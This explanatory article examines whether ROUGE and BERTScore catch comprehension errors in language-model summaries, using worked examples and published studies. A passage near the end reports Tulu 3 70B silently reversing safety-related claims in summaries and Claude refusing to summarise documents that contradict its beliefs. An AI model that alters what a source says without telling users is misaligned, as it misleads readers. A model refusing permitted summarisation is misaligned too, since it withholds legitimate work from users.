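# Do ROUGE and BERTScore Detect Comprehension Failures in Language Model Summaries?

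## What do ROUGE and BERTScore compute, and what is a comprehension failure?

ROUGE and BERTScore are automatic scores for machine-written text. Each compares the text with another, usually written by a person, and returns a number that rises as the two become more alike. Researchers use both to grade summaries, including those of large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. They have a model summarise documents that already have human-written summaries, score the model's summaries against the human ones, and average the results. The scoring takes little computation and doesn't require anyone to read the summaries.

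Perhaps for that reason, both scores are widely used. *References Matter* (2025) reports that ROUGE appears in 79% of summarisation papers from recent proceedings of three language-technology conferences, and BERTScore in 44%.

An LLM can write a fluent summary of a document that it has misread. The summary may credit a promise to the wrong person or turn an effect into a cause. A reader who knows the document will notice, but it is much less obvious whether the summary's ROUGE score or BERTScore will drop far enough to warn someone who looks only at the score. That depends first on what the scores measure. Both compare the model's summary of a text, called the source, with another summary, called the reference summary or reference.

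### How the two scores work

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in 2004 to score summaries in place of a human judge. It is based on the idea that a good summary will share much of its wording with one written by a competent person.

ROUGE-N counts shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts word pairs. A program lists the n-grams of both texts and counts the matches, *m*; an n-gram that occurs twice in one text and once in the other makes one match. It then divides *m* by two different totals:

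$$P = \frac{m}{\text{n-grams in the model's summary}}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}, \qquad F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*P* is precision, the share of the model's summary that also occurs in the reference. *R* is recall, the share of the reference that also occurs in the model's summary. Either can mislead on its own. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) point out in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* that recall may not penalise a summary for being too long, while precision favours a short one that leaves out relevant details. Most papers report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are high.

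ROUGE-L replaces the n-grams with the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that series has *ℓ* words, precision is *ℓ* divided by the length of the model's summary, recall is *ℓ* divided by the length of the reference, and F1 is calculated as before.

ROUGE matches exact words, so it gives no credit for synonyms. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) aims to fix this. In its example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR, two older word-matching metrics from machine translation, score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference.

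BERTScore begins by running both texts through a pretrained language model such as BERT, which turns every token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" next to "river" gets a different one from "bank" next to "loan". The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For each token of the reference, the program finds the most similar token in the model's summary and notes the cosine; the average of these best matches is recall. The same search in the other direction gives precision. If **r**ᵢ and **s**ⱼ are the vectors of the reference tokens and the summary tokens, all scaled to length 1 so that the product of two vectors equals their cosine, then

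$$R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,\mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{s}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\,\mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{s}_j, \qquad F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where |*r*| and |*s*| are the numbers of tokens. The matching treats each token separately. Nothing in the formula requires that the word for the person who acts in one text be matched with the word for the person who acts in the other. Whatever the score reflects of word order or grammatical role has to come in through the vectors.

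BERTScores cluster near the top of the scale because even unrelated sentences have fairly similar vectors. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) compared five summarisation systems, whose ROUGE-2 scores ranged from 4.7 to 17.0 out of 100, while their BERTScores ranged only from 70.4 to 78.9. A BERTScore of 0.75 therefore does not mean that a summary is three-quarters right. Zhang and colleagues offer an optional rescaling, (score − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the average score of randomly paired sentences. It spreads the scores out without changing the ranking of systems. Users can also choose the underlying language model and give rare words more weight, so BERTScores from different papers are comparable only if the settings match.

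Zhang and colleagues evaluated BERTScore on the output of 363 machine translation and image captioning systems, but not on summaries. This matters because a translation is supposed to say the same thing as its reference, while two good summaries of one article may select different content. *References Matter* gives an idea of how much summaries differ in content and wording. It scored human-written summaries against other people's summaries of the same documents, and the average ROUGE-L was 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9 out of 100 on three datasets, so a low score is normal even for a good summary.

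### A worked example

*Exploring the Factual Consistency in Dialogue Comprehension of Large Language Models* (She, Huang and colleagues, 2023) includes a dialogue in which Maya asks for the clothes hanging outside to be brought home. Boris replies that he is out and will tell Brian to take care of it. When asked who would bring home the clothes, ChatGPT answered "Boris". The three summaries below were made up to show how the counting works; they are not from that study, and no model wrote them.

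Suppose the reference summary is "Boris will ask Brian to bring home the clothes." One candidate summary reverses the roles: "Brian will ask Boris to bring home the clothes." Another is correct but worded differently: "Boris is out, so Brian will fetch the laundry." All three have nine words, and therefore eight word pairs, so precision, recall and F1 are equal whether we count words or word pairs.

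The misreading contains the same nine words as the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 9/9. Five of its eight pairs of adjacent words also occur in the reference (all except "Brian will", "ask Boris" and "Boris to"), so its ROUGE-2 is 5/8. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both sentences in the same order, here "will ask … to bring home the clothes". That sequence has seven words, so ROUGE-L is 7/9.

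The correct paraphrase shares only "Boris", "Brian", "will" and "the" with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 4/9. It shares no pair of adjacent words, so its ROUGE-2 is 0. The longest common subsequence has three words, "Boris … Brian … the", so its ROUGE-L is 3/9.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian will ask Boris to bring home the clothes (wrong) | 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.78 |
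| Boris is out, so Brian will fetch the laundry (right) | 0.44 | 0 | 0.33 |

The summary in which the wrong man goes to get the laundry scores highest by a wide margin on all three metrics, with a perfect ROUGE-1 score.

We can't calculate BERTScore for these sentences by hand because it depends on a particular model's vectors, but we can infer some things from the formula. "Fetch" and "laundry" would get partial credit, so the paraphrase would score higher than it does under ROUGE. Every token in the misreading also appears in the reference, so the misreading would score 1.00 if the vectors ignored context. Because the vectors do reflect context, the score will be somewhat lower, by an amount that depends on how much the model's vector for "Boris" changes when Boris goes from asking to being asked.

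Zhang and colleagues tested whether metrics score true paraphrases higher than false ones. They used sentence pairs in which a swap of words may or may not have changed the meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York." They measured the probability that a randomly chosen true paraphrase outscores a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance. ROUGE-L fell from 0.740 on ordinary question pairs to 0.536 on the swapped ones, and BERTScore fell from 0.761 to 0.685. Zhang and colleagues call BERTScore's drop slight, and it is small compared with ROUGE-L's, but BERTScore still ranked the false paraphrase higher in nearly a third of comparisons on the swapped pairs.

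Errors other than swapped roles can also produce such a result. Rudd and colleagues at Google give the example of a reference about the Apollo 11 mission. One candidate copies its phrasing but says that the astronauts landed on Mars and brought back Martian samples, while another correctly describes the Moon landing in different words. If we count single words and split possessives and initials at the punctuation, 31 of the 35 words in the Mars summary match the reference, compared with 23 of the 46 in the correct one. Their ROUGE-1 F1 scores are about 0.68 and 0.45, respectively.

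These invented examples show that a wrong summary can outscore a correct one. Both wrong summaries share more wording with the reference than a real summary normally would, because a model that has never seen the reference has no particular reason to reproduce it. How often real summaries with errors outscore correct ones is an empirical question that invented examples can't answer.

### Comparison with a reference and comparison with the source

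The formulas above do not use the source document, so a program can compute ROUGE or BERTScore from the summary and the reference alone. *Less is More* (2026), a paper on summaries of scientific articles, notes that such metrics do not directly verify whether the source supports a summary's claims. An error changes the score only to the extent that it makes the summary's wording, or its vectors in the case of BERTScore, less like the reference's.

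This problem is larger because the reference is often not a reliable stand-in for the source. Maynez and colleagues asked trained annotators to compare 500 BBC news articles with their references, which were the introductory sentences journalists had written for them. In 76.9% of the references, the annotators marked content that the article did not support. Most of it was presumably true, since the journalists knew things that the rest of the article left out. That dataset is an extreme case. For the everyday chats that include the Maya and Boris exchange, She and colleagues cite an earlier annotation that found errors in 9.3% of the human summaries. In both settings, a model can lose points for keeping strictly to its source.

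Other methods compare the summary with the source instead of a reference. Many use natural language inference models, which predict whether the source entails a statement in the summary, meaning that the statement must be true if the source is. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) describes these reference-free metrics as a response to the limits of reference-based ones. Still others prompt an LLM to grade the summary.

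ROUGE and BERTScore can also be computed against the source. According to *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026), this can narrow the gap between similarity scores and other methods of checking facts. But the laundry example suggests a limit. If the comparison text is the Maya and Boris exchange, including the speakers' names, it contains seven of the nine words in the correct sentence "Boris will ask Brian to bring home the clothes". The reversed sentence uses the same words, so ROUGE-1 precision is 0.78 for both. ROUGE-2 precision is 4/8 for the correct sentence and 3/8 for the reversed one, a difference of one word pair, "Brian to". Changing the comparison text can help, but counting words shared with the source is still far from checking whether the source supports the summary.

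### Kinds of error

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) finds several overlapping classifications of hallucinations in use and no unified framework, so a few terms for summary errors need defining here.

A summary is faithful, or factually consistent, if the source supports every statement in it. A summary has good coverage if it includes what matters in the source, and a failure of coverage is called an omission. *SAUCE* (Sung, Kandula and colleagues, 2026) measures both as percentages. It breaks texts into small factual statements, then computes faithfulness as the share of the summary's facts that the source entails, and coverage as the share of the source's most important facts that the summary entails.

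A summary can be faithful to its source but cover little of it. For example, "Maya and Boris discussed some clothes" is entirely faithful but nearly useless. Sung and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise telephone conversations in four languages, once from accurate English translations and once from the error-ridden output of automatic transcription and translation. With the error-ridden input, coverage fell by nearly half, but faithfulness stayed above 90% because GPT-4o wrote vaguer summaries, which are less likely to contain false statements.

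A summary can be true but unfaithful if it adds facts that its source doesn't contain. Maynez and colleagues discuss an article about the London mayoral election that never mentions the year. One model's summary correctly added "2016" from its training. It is disputed whether such additions should count against a summary. Maynez and colleagues are willing to accept true additions that improve the summary. *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026) is stricter about the source, and considers an explanation's evidential status changed if the source attributes it to somebody but the summary asserts it without qualification.

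*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) defines a hallucination in a summary as any claim that the source contradicts or does not support. Maynez and colleagues distinguish two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents information in the source, as when a summary of the same election article called Sadiq Khan, a candidate, a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds information that the source lacks, like the year 2016. *From Tokens to Semantics* lists ten narrower types, including entity swaps (attributing a fact to the wrong party), invented causal links, and dropped qualifiers that make tentative claims definite.

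The reversed laundry summary is unfaithful. It is an intrinsic hallucination, since both men and the clothes are in the source and only the relation between them is wrong, and on the list of ten it is an entity swap. It also has poorer coverage because it omits the one thing Maya would want to know, that Brian is being given the task. The correct paraphrase is slightly imprecise too. Boris said only that he would tell Brian, while "Brian will fetch the laundry" assumes that Brian will agree. Most readers would accept that, but a strict annotator might mark a dropped qualifier.

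All these terms describe a relation between two texts, so anyone who has both texts can check it. A comprehension failure is a summary error, such as swapped roles, a wrong cause or a missed implication, that is best explained by the model having misread the source. Calling an error a comprehension failure is therefore a claim about its cause, which the summary alone rarely establishes. She et al. are careful to say that inconsistencies "may indicate" incorrect comprehension.

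Intrinsic hallucinations are the obvious candidates for comprehension failures, but they can also occur without one. Maynez and colleagues found them in 16.9% to 19.9% of the summaries from four systems, and attribute the systems' tendency to produce them to a lack of "document-level understanding and inference". Those systems were small neural networks that predate LLMs, so the rates are only of historical interest. The human-written references also contained intrinsic hallucinations in 7.4% of cases, although the journalists presumably understood their own stories. The paper gives the hypothetical example of an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President without connecting them. A journalist who knows the connection and writes "President Obama" has misread nothing, but the phrase still meets the definition of an intrinsic hallucination.

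Extrinsic additions are less often a sign of misreading, since a model may understand an article and still add a date from memory. Omissions are the hardest to interpret. A summary that never mentions Brian may come from a model that missed the handover, or from one that understood it but treated the clothes as the main point.

Even if a real model had written the reversed summary, it would not prove that the model misread the source. Misreading would be the most likely explanation, but a model that read the source correctly could produce the same nine words through a writing error. ChatGPT's answer of "Boris" to a direct question about the dialogue is better evidence of a misreading, because answering the question involves little choice of wording or content.

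## How do researchers establish that a model misunderstood its source?

To test whether ROUGE or BERTScore drops when a model misreads its source, researchers need summaries in which somebody has already found the misreadings. They usually get these through error annotation, in which people compare each summary with its source and mark every statement the source does not support. If the marked summaries score lower than the clean ones, the metric responds to errors. Because researchers judge the metric against these annotations, mistakes in the annotations lead to mistakes in the evaluation. The annotations also show only that a summary is wrong, and few studies try to establish whether the model misunderstood the source.

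### Turning errors into questions

She and colleagues, whose study contains the laundry dialogue, did try. They had five models summarise 150 conversations from SAMSum, a collection of made-up messenger chats, producing 750 summaries. The models were ChatGPT and four smaller ones: Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Flan-T5-11B. When a summary was too vague to be wrong, for instance because it called the speakers "the group", the researchers discarded it and prompted the model again. The study's error rates are therefore probably higher than an ordinary user would see, since the vague summaries would have counted as correct.

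Five annotators, who knew that the aim was to test how well LLMs understand conversations, checked every summary against its chat. They looked for five types of error:

- a participant added, left out or swapped for another
- a pronoun that refers to the wrong person
- an event that does not occur in the chat
- a wrong time or place
- a statement that contradicts the chat

When annotators found an error, they named its type and corrected the summary with as few changes as possible. Their agreement coefficient was 0.83, where 1 is complete agreement. On average, 26.8% of the five models' summaries contained an error. ChatGPT had the lowest rate, with errors in 24 of its 150 summaries (16%). GPT-4, which She et al. added later, made errors in 17. Wrong participants were the most common type of error.

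A wrong summary could be a slip in the writing rather than a misunderstanding, so the next step was to ask models directly about the disputed points. The annotators compared each faulty summary with its corrected version and wrote questions whose answers differ between the two. In one chat, friends discuss a trip to Madagascar, and a summary leaves out one of the travellers, John. The annotators asked who is going, how many people are going, and whether John is going. Each question came with two possible answers, one from the corrected summary and one from the faulty one. She and colleagues also added 750 summaries from an earlier study, written by people and by four systems built on BART, a smaller language model that predates LLMs. That made 1,500 summaries in total, of which 446 were faulty, and these yielded 1,484 questions.

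| Model | Summaries with an error (%) | Questions answered wrongly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 40.0 | 48.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 34.7 | 46.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 25.3 | 40.5 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 18.0 | 24.8 |
| ChatGPT | 16.0 | 26.1 |
| GPT-4 | 11.3 | 18.5 |

Each question has two options, so a model that guesses gets about half of them wrong, and Alpaca-7B did hardly better than that. GPT-4 still failed 18.5%, but the questions cover only passages that some earlier summary had got wrong, so this is not its error rate on chats in general. On DREAM, an older set of questions about dialogues from listening exams, GPT-4 failed only 3.3%.

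Some of the questions are open to dispute. In one chat, Brian suggests not doing the homework and Lena replies that she won't risk it. The question is "Is Lena not going to do the homework?", and ChatGPT's "yes" counts as a misreading. But "yes" is an ambiguous answer to a negative question, so the question's phrasing may be at fault. The Madagascar answer also depends on an inference, because in the part of the chat that She and colleagues print, John appears only as someone Marsha planned the trip with.

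### Error rates for newer models

Newer models still make errors, but the rates depend heavily on how researchers count them. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had 28 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, each summarise 1,800 conversations, from short chats to long meetings. The resulting 50,400 summaries were too many for people to check, so the researchers used an LLM, DeepSeek-V3.2, to measure faithfulness, again as the share of a summary's factual statements that the source supports. Scores ranged from 91.0% to 96.4%, with GPT-5 the highest.

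The summaries contained about 1.1 million statements, or roughly 22 each. If 4% of a model's statements are unsupported, it makes almost one unsupported statement per summary on average.

The scores are also approximate. Three people judged a sample of 2,625 statements, and their agreement was only 0.63. The LLM's balanced accuracy against their majority verdict was 0.871. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported statements it recognised and the share of unsupported ones it caught, so guessing would give 0.5. When only a few percent of statements are unsupported, even a small rate of false alarms can change the result considerably. The annotators could also consult other LLMs on difficult cases, so the human check was not fully independent of the kind of system it was checking.

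In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, summarise 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Two experienced annotators checked every summary for ten types of error, and the researchers settled disagreements. They found at least one hallucination in 70.3% of the summaries.

The list of errors is strict. It includes crediting a remark to the wrong speaker, linking the wrong things together and changing the meaning of what somebody said, all of which could come from misreading. But it also includes reporting the turns of the conversation in the wrong order and adding an explanation that no speaker gave. In a common ordering error, the summary says that a person made a request and stated their requirements before the assistant asked a clarifying question, when the requirements were actually the answer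 to that question. A reader who wants to know what the person asked for loses very little. The 70.3% therefore does not show that Llama 3.3 reads worse than ChatGPT did in 2023.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined conclusions that are broader than the source's, an error that is much easier to overlook. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two experts coded each text for three signs of a broad conclusion: dropping the quantities to speak about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), putting a past result into the present tense, and recommending an action. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them, and agreement was between 0.79 and 0.95.

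Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for a summary of each, 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained one, as did 46 of DeepSeek's, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's. For full-length articles, they also compared the models' summaries with expert summaries written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. The tense criterion is strict, though, because it counts changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" in a summary of a coffee trial as an overgeneralisation, and many careful human writers would make that change.

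### What annotators miss

The agreement of 0.83 among She and colleagues' annotators suggests that they applied the same standard, but it doesn't show that they found all the errors. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) tested whether annotators find all the errors, using 32 short stories that amateurs had posted on Reddit. GPT and Claude models from 2024 and earlier wrote three summaries of each story, 96 in all.

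The results depended heavily on who judged the summaries. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated 97% of them faithful. Freelancers from the platform Upwork rated 64% faithful, and the researchers 45%. Subbiah and colleagues dropped the Mechanical Turk workers and compared three procedures.

In the first, three Upwork workers judged every sentence separately, and a summary counted as faulty if at least two of them rejected the same sentence. Their agreement was 0.85, high enough that most researchers would accept the labels as reliable. They found 35 faulty summaries.

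In the second, three of the researchers judged whole summaries and then discussed them until they agreed. Before the discussion, all three agreed on only 46% of the labels. The researchers found 19 faulty summaries that the workers had passed, but passed 11 that the workers had caught.

The third procedure used GPT-4 to suggest possible errors, and three new workers decided which were real. It found six faulty summaries that both other groups had missed, but it also produced many false alarms because the suggestions swayed the workers. The researchers had to filter out the false alarms by hand.

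After Subbiah and colleagues combined the results, 60 of the 96 summaries were faulty, and the faithful share fell from 63.5% to 37.5%. Some of the errors found late are ones that a comprehension test should catch. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband insults her, but the summary attributes both actions to the same man. Only the procedure with GPT-4 found this error. In another, the narrator says of his valentine that "her heart was mine", and later cuts out her heart to eat it. The summary describes him as dreaming of finding love, and the Upwork workers did not flag this.

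This affects how well a metric appears to perform. If a metric gave low scores to some of the 25 summaries whose errors the first procedure missed, those scores would count as mistakes under the first set of labels but as correct under the combined labels.

*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) found a more systematic problem with human labels. Many datasets give each summary a single yes-or-no label, and by the usual definition one unsupported sentence is enough for a "no". The researchers had five LLMs judge each sentence of the summaries in four such datasets, and checked whether the human label followed the worst sentence, as the definition requires, or the average of all sentences. The label followed the average more closely with all five LLMs in two datasets, and with three of the five in the other two. People apparently tend to pass a summary that is mostly right.

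A manual check supports this. It covered 78 sentences that all five LLMs had flagged in summaries people had labelled faithful. Of these, 61 were wrong, and the share ranged from 50% to 89% across datasets. A swapped role or a reversed cause often takes up one sentence in an otherwise accurate summary, so labels of this type are likely to miss it. A metric can then agree with the human labels partly because it misses the same errors.

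Yes-or-no labels treat a summary with one wrong sentence the same as a summary full of them. In *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, Zhong and Litman (2025) compared these labels with the share of correct sentences in summaries of long documents, and concluded that the share is a better basis for testing automatic checkers.

### From an error to a misreading

An error that annotators have marked correctly has at least four possible causes. The model may have misread the source, or it may have written carelessly, as with the reversed laundry summary. Part of a long source may have had little influence on the output, or the model may have used something from its training to fill a gap or replace what the source said. Researchers cannot tell these causes apart by annotation alone, however careful it is. The error rates reported by Ramnath, Subbiah, Zhou and their colleagues are therefore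 upper limits on the rate of comprehension failure among the errors they found, and nobody knows how far below those limits the true rate is.

**Lost context** is the easiest explanation to test, because researchers can compare short and long sources. Zhou and colleagues found that long sources mainly reduced coverage. GPT-4o's summaries included 80.2% of the key facts in customer service chats, which average 266 tokens, but only 36.5% of those in meetings, which average over 10,000. Faithfulness, however, was usually lowest for everyday chats, the shortest sources, at 215 tokens on average. GPT-5 scored 93.1% on these and 98.2% on meetings. Because 215 tokens fit easily in a model's context, lost context can't be the main reason for those errors. Zhou and colleagues attribute them to how informal and open-ended everyday chats are. The model may have misread such chats, but it may also have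 filled in what the speakers left unsaid.

Careless wording is harder to rule out. She and colleagues reduce its influence by asking the model direct questions, and asking about the same fact in several ways makes a lucky guess less likely to hide a misreading. Still, a question draws attention to a detail that a summariser had to find unaided, so a model may answer correctly about something it got wrong in its summary. The most convincing evidence would be a model that makes the same mistake in its summary and its answers. The published rates do not show this, because they cover all 1,484 questions together, and only 24 of the 446 faulty summaries behind those questions were ChatGPT's own.

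The overgeneralised science summaries suggest that an error can come from how a model words a finding rather than from misunderstanding it. One study found that patients who took aspirin after joint surgery had more blood clots than those who took enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised this as enoxaparin being "more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots. The summary correctly identifies which drug worked better, so the model evidently processed the finding, but it turns a result about joint surgery patients into a general claim.

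Peters and Chin-Yee also changed the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature 0, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Because temperature does not change how the model processes the source, at least some of these errors arise during writing. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect, but did not test, that training for helpfulness is partly responsible, because the people who rate answers may prefer confident, widely applicable statements.

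Detecting when a model relies on **background knowledge** requires a different design, because the model may be able to summarize a familiar subject correctly without using the source. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Zahraei, Singh and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of documents that resemble reports of large studies. The documents in each pair differ only in their central claim, which agrees with what models have learned in one version and contradicts it in the other. A faithful summary reports whichever claim its document makes.

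Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to 99% of the documents that agreed with its beliefs but only 66.7% of those that contradicted them. The two versions of each document have the same length, structure and style, so a general inability to read such documents cannot explain the difference. The gap nearly disappeared on subjects where models have no firm belief, such as political and historical judgements.

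When the claim concerned safety, Claude usually failed by refusing to summarise, which is easy to tell apart from misreading. Tulu 3 70B, an open model, instead wrote summaries that stated the opposite of the source for 46.9% of the contradicting safety documents, without indicating the change. Anyone who compared only the source and the summary would take this for a serious comprehension failure.

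An earlier version of the same model reversed only 6.2% of these claims and summarised 90.9% of the documents faithfully. Between the two versions, the model went through preference training, which teaches a model to produce the kind of answer that raters prefer. This training is unlikely to have made the model worse at reading. More plausibly, it taught the model not to repeat such claims. Zahraei and colleagues used an LLM to classify the summaries, but its labels closely matched the human labels they checked it against, and classifier error is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

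A model may also know a particular document from its training. *STORYSUMM* used little-known stories partly for this reason. In one test, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) had GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi models write an abstract for the paper itself, which was not public when the models were trained. A claim-by-claim check against the text still found errors. The models could not have remembered the document, although general knowledge of the subject could have influenced their abstracts.

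An accurate summary also doesn't prove that the model understood its source. A model can produce one by copying the article's main sentences. When Zahraei and colleagues' documents agree with what the model learned in training, it can get them right without using them, so only the contradicting versions show that the source had any influence. A model can copy from those too. Questions are a better test if the answer doesn't appear word for word in the source. To say how many people are going to Madagascar, for example, a model has to work out who agreed to come and then count them.

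Stories are useful for a similar reason, since a summary can copy "her heart was mine" without conveying the murder. But readers are also more likely to disagree about what a story means, so some researchers have asked writers to judge summaries of their own work. A writer can say with authority that a summary gets the story wrong, but has as much difficulty as any other reader in telling why the model got it wrong.

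## How can a summary that misreads its source still score well?

Researchers test how much a misreading lowers ROUGE or BERTScore by introducing controlled errors into a correct text and computing the score again. Because they choose the errors, they know exactly what is wrong, unlike annotators of real summaries. But these errors may not resemble the mistakes models make.

### One wrong word among many

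Many misreadings affect only a word or two. Suppose a summary copies a 100-word reference but gets one name wrong. Its ROUGE-1 is 0.99, and its ROUGE-2 is about 0.98 because the wrong name breaks two of the 99 word pairs. BERTScore falls even less, since the wrong name still gets credit for its closest match. If the text has *n* tokens, the cosine of that match is *c*, and the other vectors hardly change, then

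$$F1 \approx 1-\frac{1-c}{n}$$

If a 100-token summary gets a one-token name wrong, the wrong name has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the correct one, and every other token matches perfectly, the summary's BERTScore is 0.998. BERTScore averages over tokens and gives the name the same weight as any other, so the same error lowers the score less in a longer summary.

Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives*, had GPT-4o put a factual error into every sentence of the reference plot summaries of 50 films by replacing a few words. They then scored the altered summaries against the originals. ROUGE-L fell from 100 to 81.6 and BERTScore from 100 to 92.2. Their own checker, which compares each statement with the film's script, accepted 95.4% of the statements before the change and 40.8% after it.

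GPT-4o-mini's summaries of the same films had a ROUGE-L of 12.7 and a BERTScore of 60.0, although the checker accepted 81.1% of their statements. This is not a fair test of the metrics, because a model that has not seen the reference would not reproduce its wording. But it also suggests that errors lower the scores of real summaries less than the experiment implies. At a ROUGE-L of 12.7, most of a summary's words are outside the sequence it shares with the reference, and changing one of those words usually does not change the score.

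Jeong and colleagues also tested the reverse, having GPT-4o-mini correct the statements that the checker had rejected. After three rounds, the checker accepted 93.3% of the statements, up from 81.1%. Part of that gain is to be expected, since the checker also guided the corrections. ROUGE-1 rose from 31.8 to 34.3 and ROUGE-L from 12.7 to 13.5. BERTScore rose only from 60.0 to 60.2, so it barely reflected the corrections.

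Adding more errors to a summary does not reliably lower its ROUGE score either. *GO FIGURE* (2020) tested metrics on reference summaries with injected errors and found that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L did not measure factual inconsistency accurately across different kinds of text. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) notes that in this type of test, ROUGE sometimes gave the more corrupted summaries higher scores.

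An error can leave a summary's ROUGE score unchanged if the reference doesn't mention the subject. Suppose a reference reports that a committee met and elected a chair, but leaves out the budget. Two summaries are identical except that one says the committee approved the budget and the other says it rejected the budget. If neither verb occurs in the reference, the two summaries get the same ROUGE scores. Telling which one is wrong requires the source, which ROUGE doesn't use.

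### Shared topic and shared information

A summary that gets a committee's budget decision wrong is still about the committee and the budget. In *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, Deutsch and Roth (2021) asked how much of a score comes from sharing a topic in this way. In their example, the reference is "Federer beat Nadal yesterday." The summary "Nadal lost to Federer" contains much the same information, while "Federer and Nadal's match was close" shares only the topic.

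ROUGE and BERTScore both add up matched pairs of tokens, so one can check whether the two tokens in each pair belong to phrases that express the same information.

For their first analysis, Deutsch and Roth used summaries by 58 systems from a 2008 evaluation campaign. Experts had divided these summaries and their references into small units of meaning and given phrases with the same meaning the same label. Only 25% of the average ROUGE-1 score came from pairs of tokens with matching labels, and only 15% of the average BERTScore. The ROUGE figure is a high estimate, because when a token could pair with several others, they chose the pairing that produced the most matching labels. BERTScore probably does worse because it pairs every token with something, even when the other text contains nothing equivalent.

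The second analysis sorted the pairs by grammar. Nouns, names, verbs and other keywords on their own counted as signs of a shared topic. A verb counted as shared information only if its subject, object or both also matched. The researchers added news summaries by two newer systems, from 2017 and 2019.

| Share of the score from | ROUGE-1, 2008 systems | BERTScore, 2008 systems | ROUGE-1, news | BERTScore, news |
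|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic words | 70.6% | 57.9% | 75.0% | 59.2% |
| Stopwords | 54.6% | 32.4% | 48.4% | 28.7% |
| Verbs with subject or object | 2.2% | 0.9% | 6.7% | 3.2% |

The shares in a column do not add up to 100%, partly because the categories overlap. For example, a "the" inside a noun phrase counts both as a topic word and as a stopword. The bottom row understates how much information the texts share because, as Deutsch and Roth acknowledge, a phrase like "the Turkish journalist" conveys information without a verb. The 25% and 15% are more reliable because they depend on people's judgement of meaning, but they support the same conclusion, that the scores mostly reflect whether two summaries discuss the same topic.

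Deutsch and Roth computed ROUGE from noun phrases alone and compared it with people's ratings of the summaries. The correlation was 0.45 for individual summaries, against 0.49 for ordinary ROUGE, and 0.79 for whole systems, against 0.80. So a metric can agree with human ratings almost as well as ordinary ROUGE does even if it ignores what the people in a summary did.

All these systems predate LLMs, and the exact shares would differ for newer models. But the scores still add up the same kinds of pairs, and a model that misreads an article usually stays on the article's subject. Straying from the subject does lower ROUGE. In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) appended sentences from unrelated documents to summaries of scientific papers, and ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L fell with each addition. The result for BERTScore is unclear because the study reports no defined correlation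 between the score and the number of added sentences, but also reports that every addition moved the score in the expected direction.

### Word order and roles

ROUGE-1 ignores word order. *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) scrambled the words of summaries by T5-small, a small older model, and ROUGE-1 scored the originals and the scrambled copies the same. BERTScore separated originals from damaged copies in 60% of cases across this test and two others that dropped or replaced words. ROUGE-2, which depends on neighbouring words, did best on the scrambling test.

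Misreadings are more likely to move whole phrases than to scramble a sentence, though, and moving phrases leaves most adjacent word pairs intact. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "A because B" turning into "B because A". Suppose A and B are ten words each, with no words in common. The swap breaks only the two pairs next to "because", so ROUGE-2 is still 18/20, or 0.9, and ROUGE-1 is 1. ROUGE-L detects this swap better. It drops to 10/21, or 0.48, because the longest series of words in the same order is now just one of the two phrases. When the swapped parts are single names, as in the laundry example, ROUGE-L falls much less.

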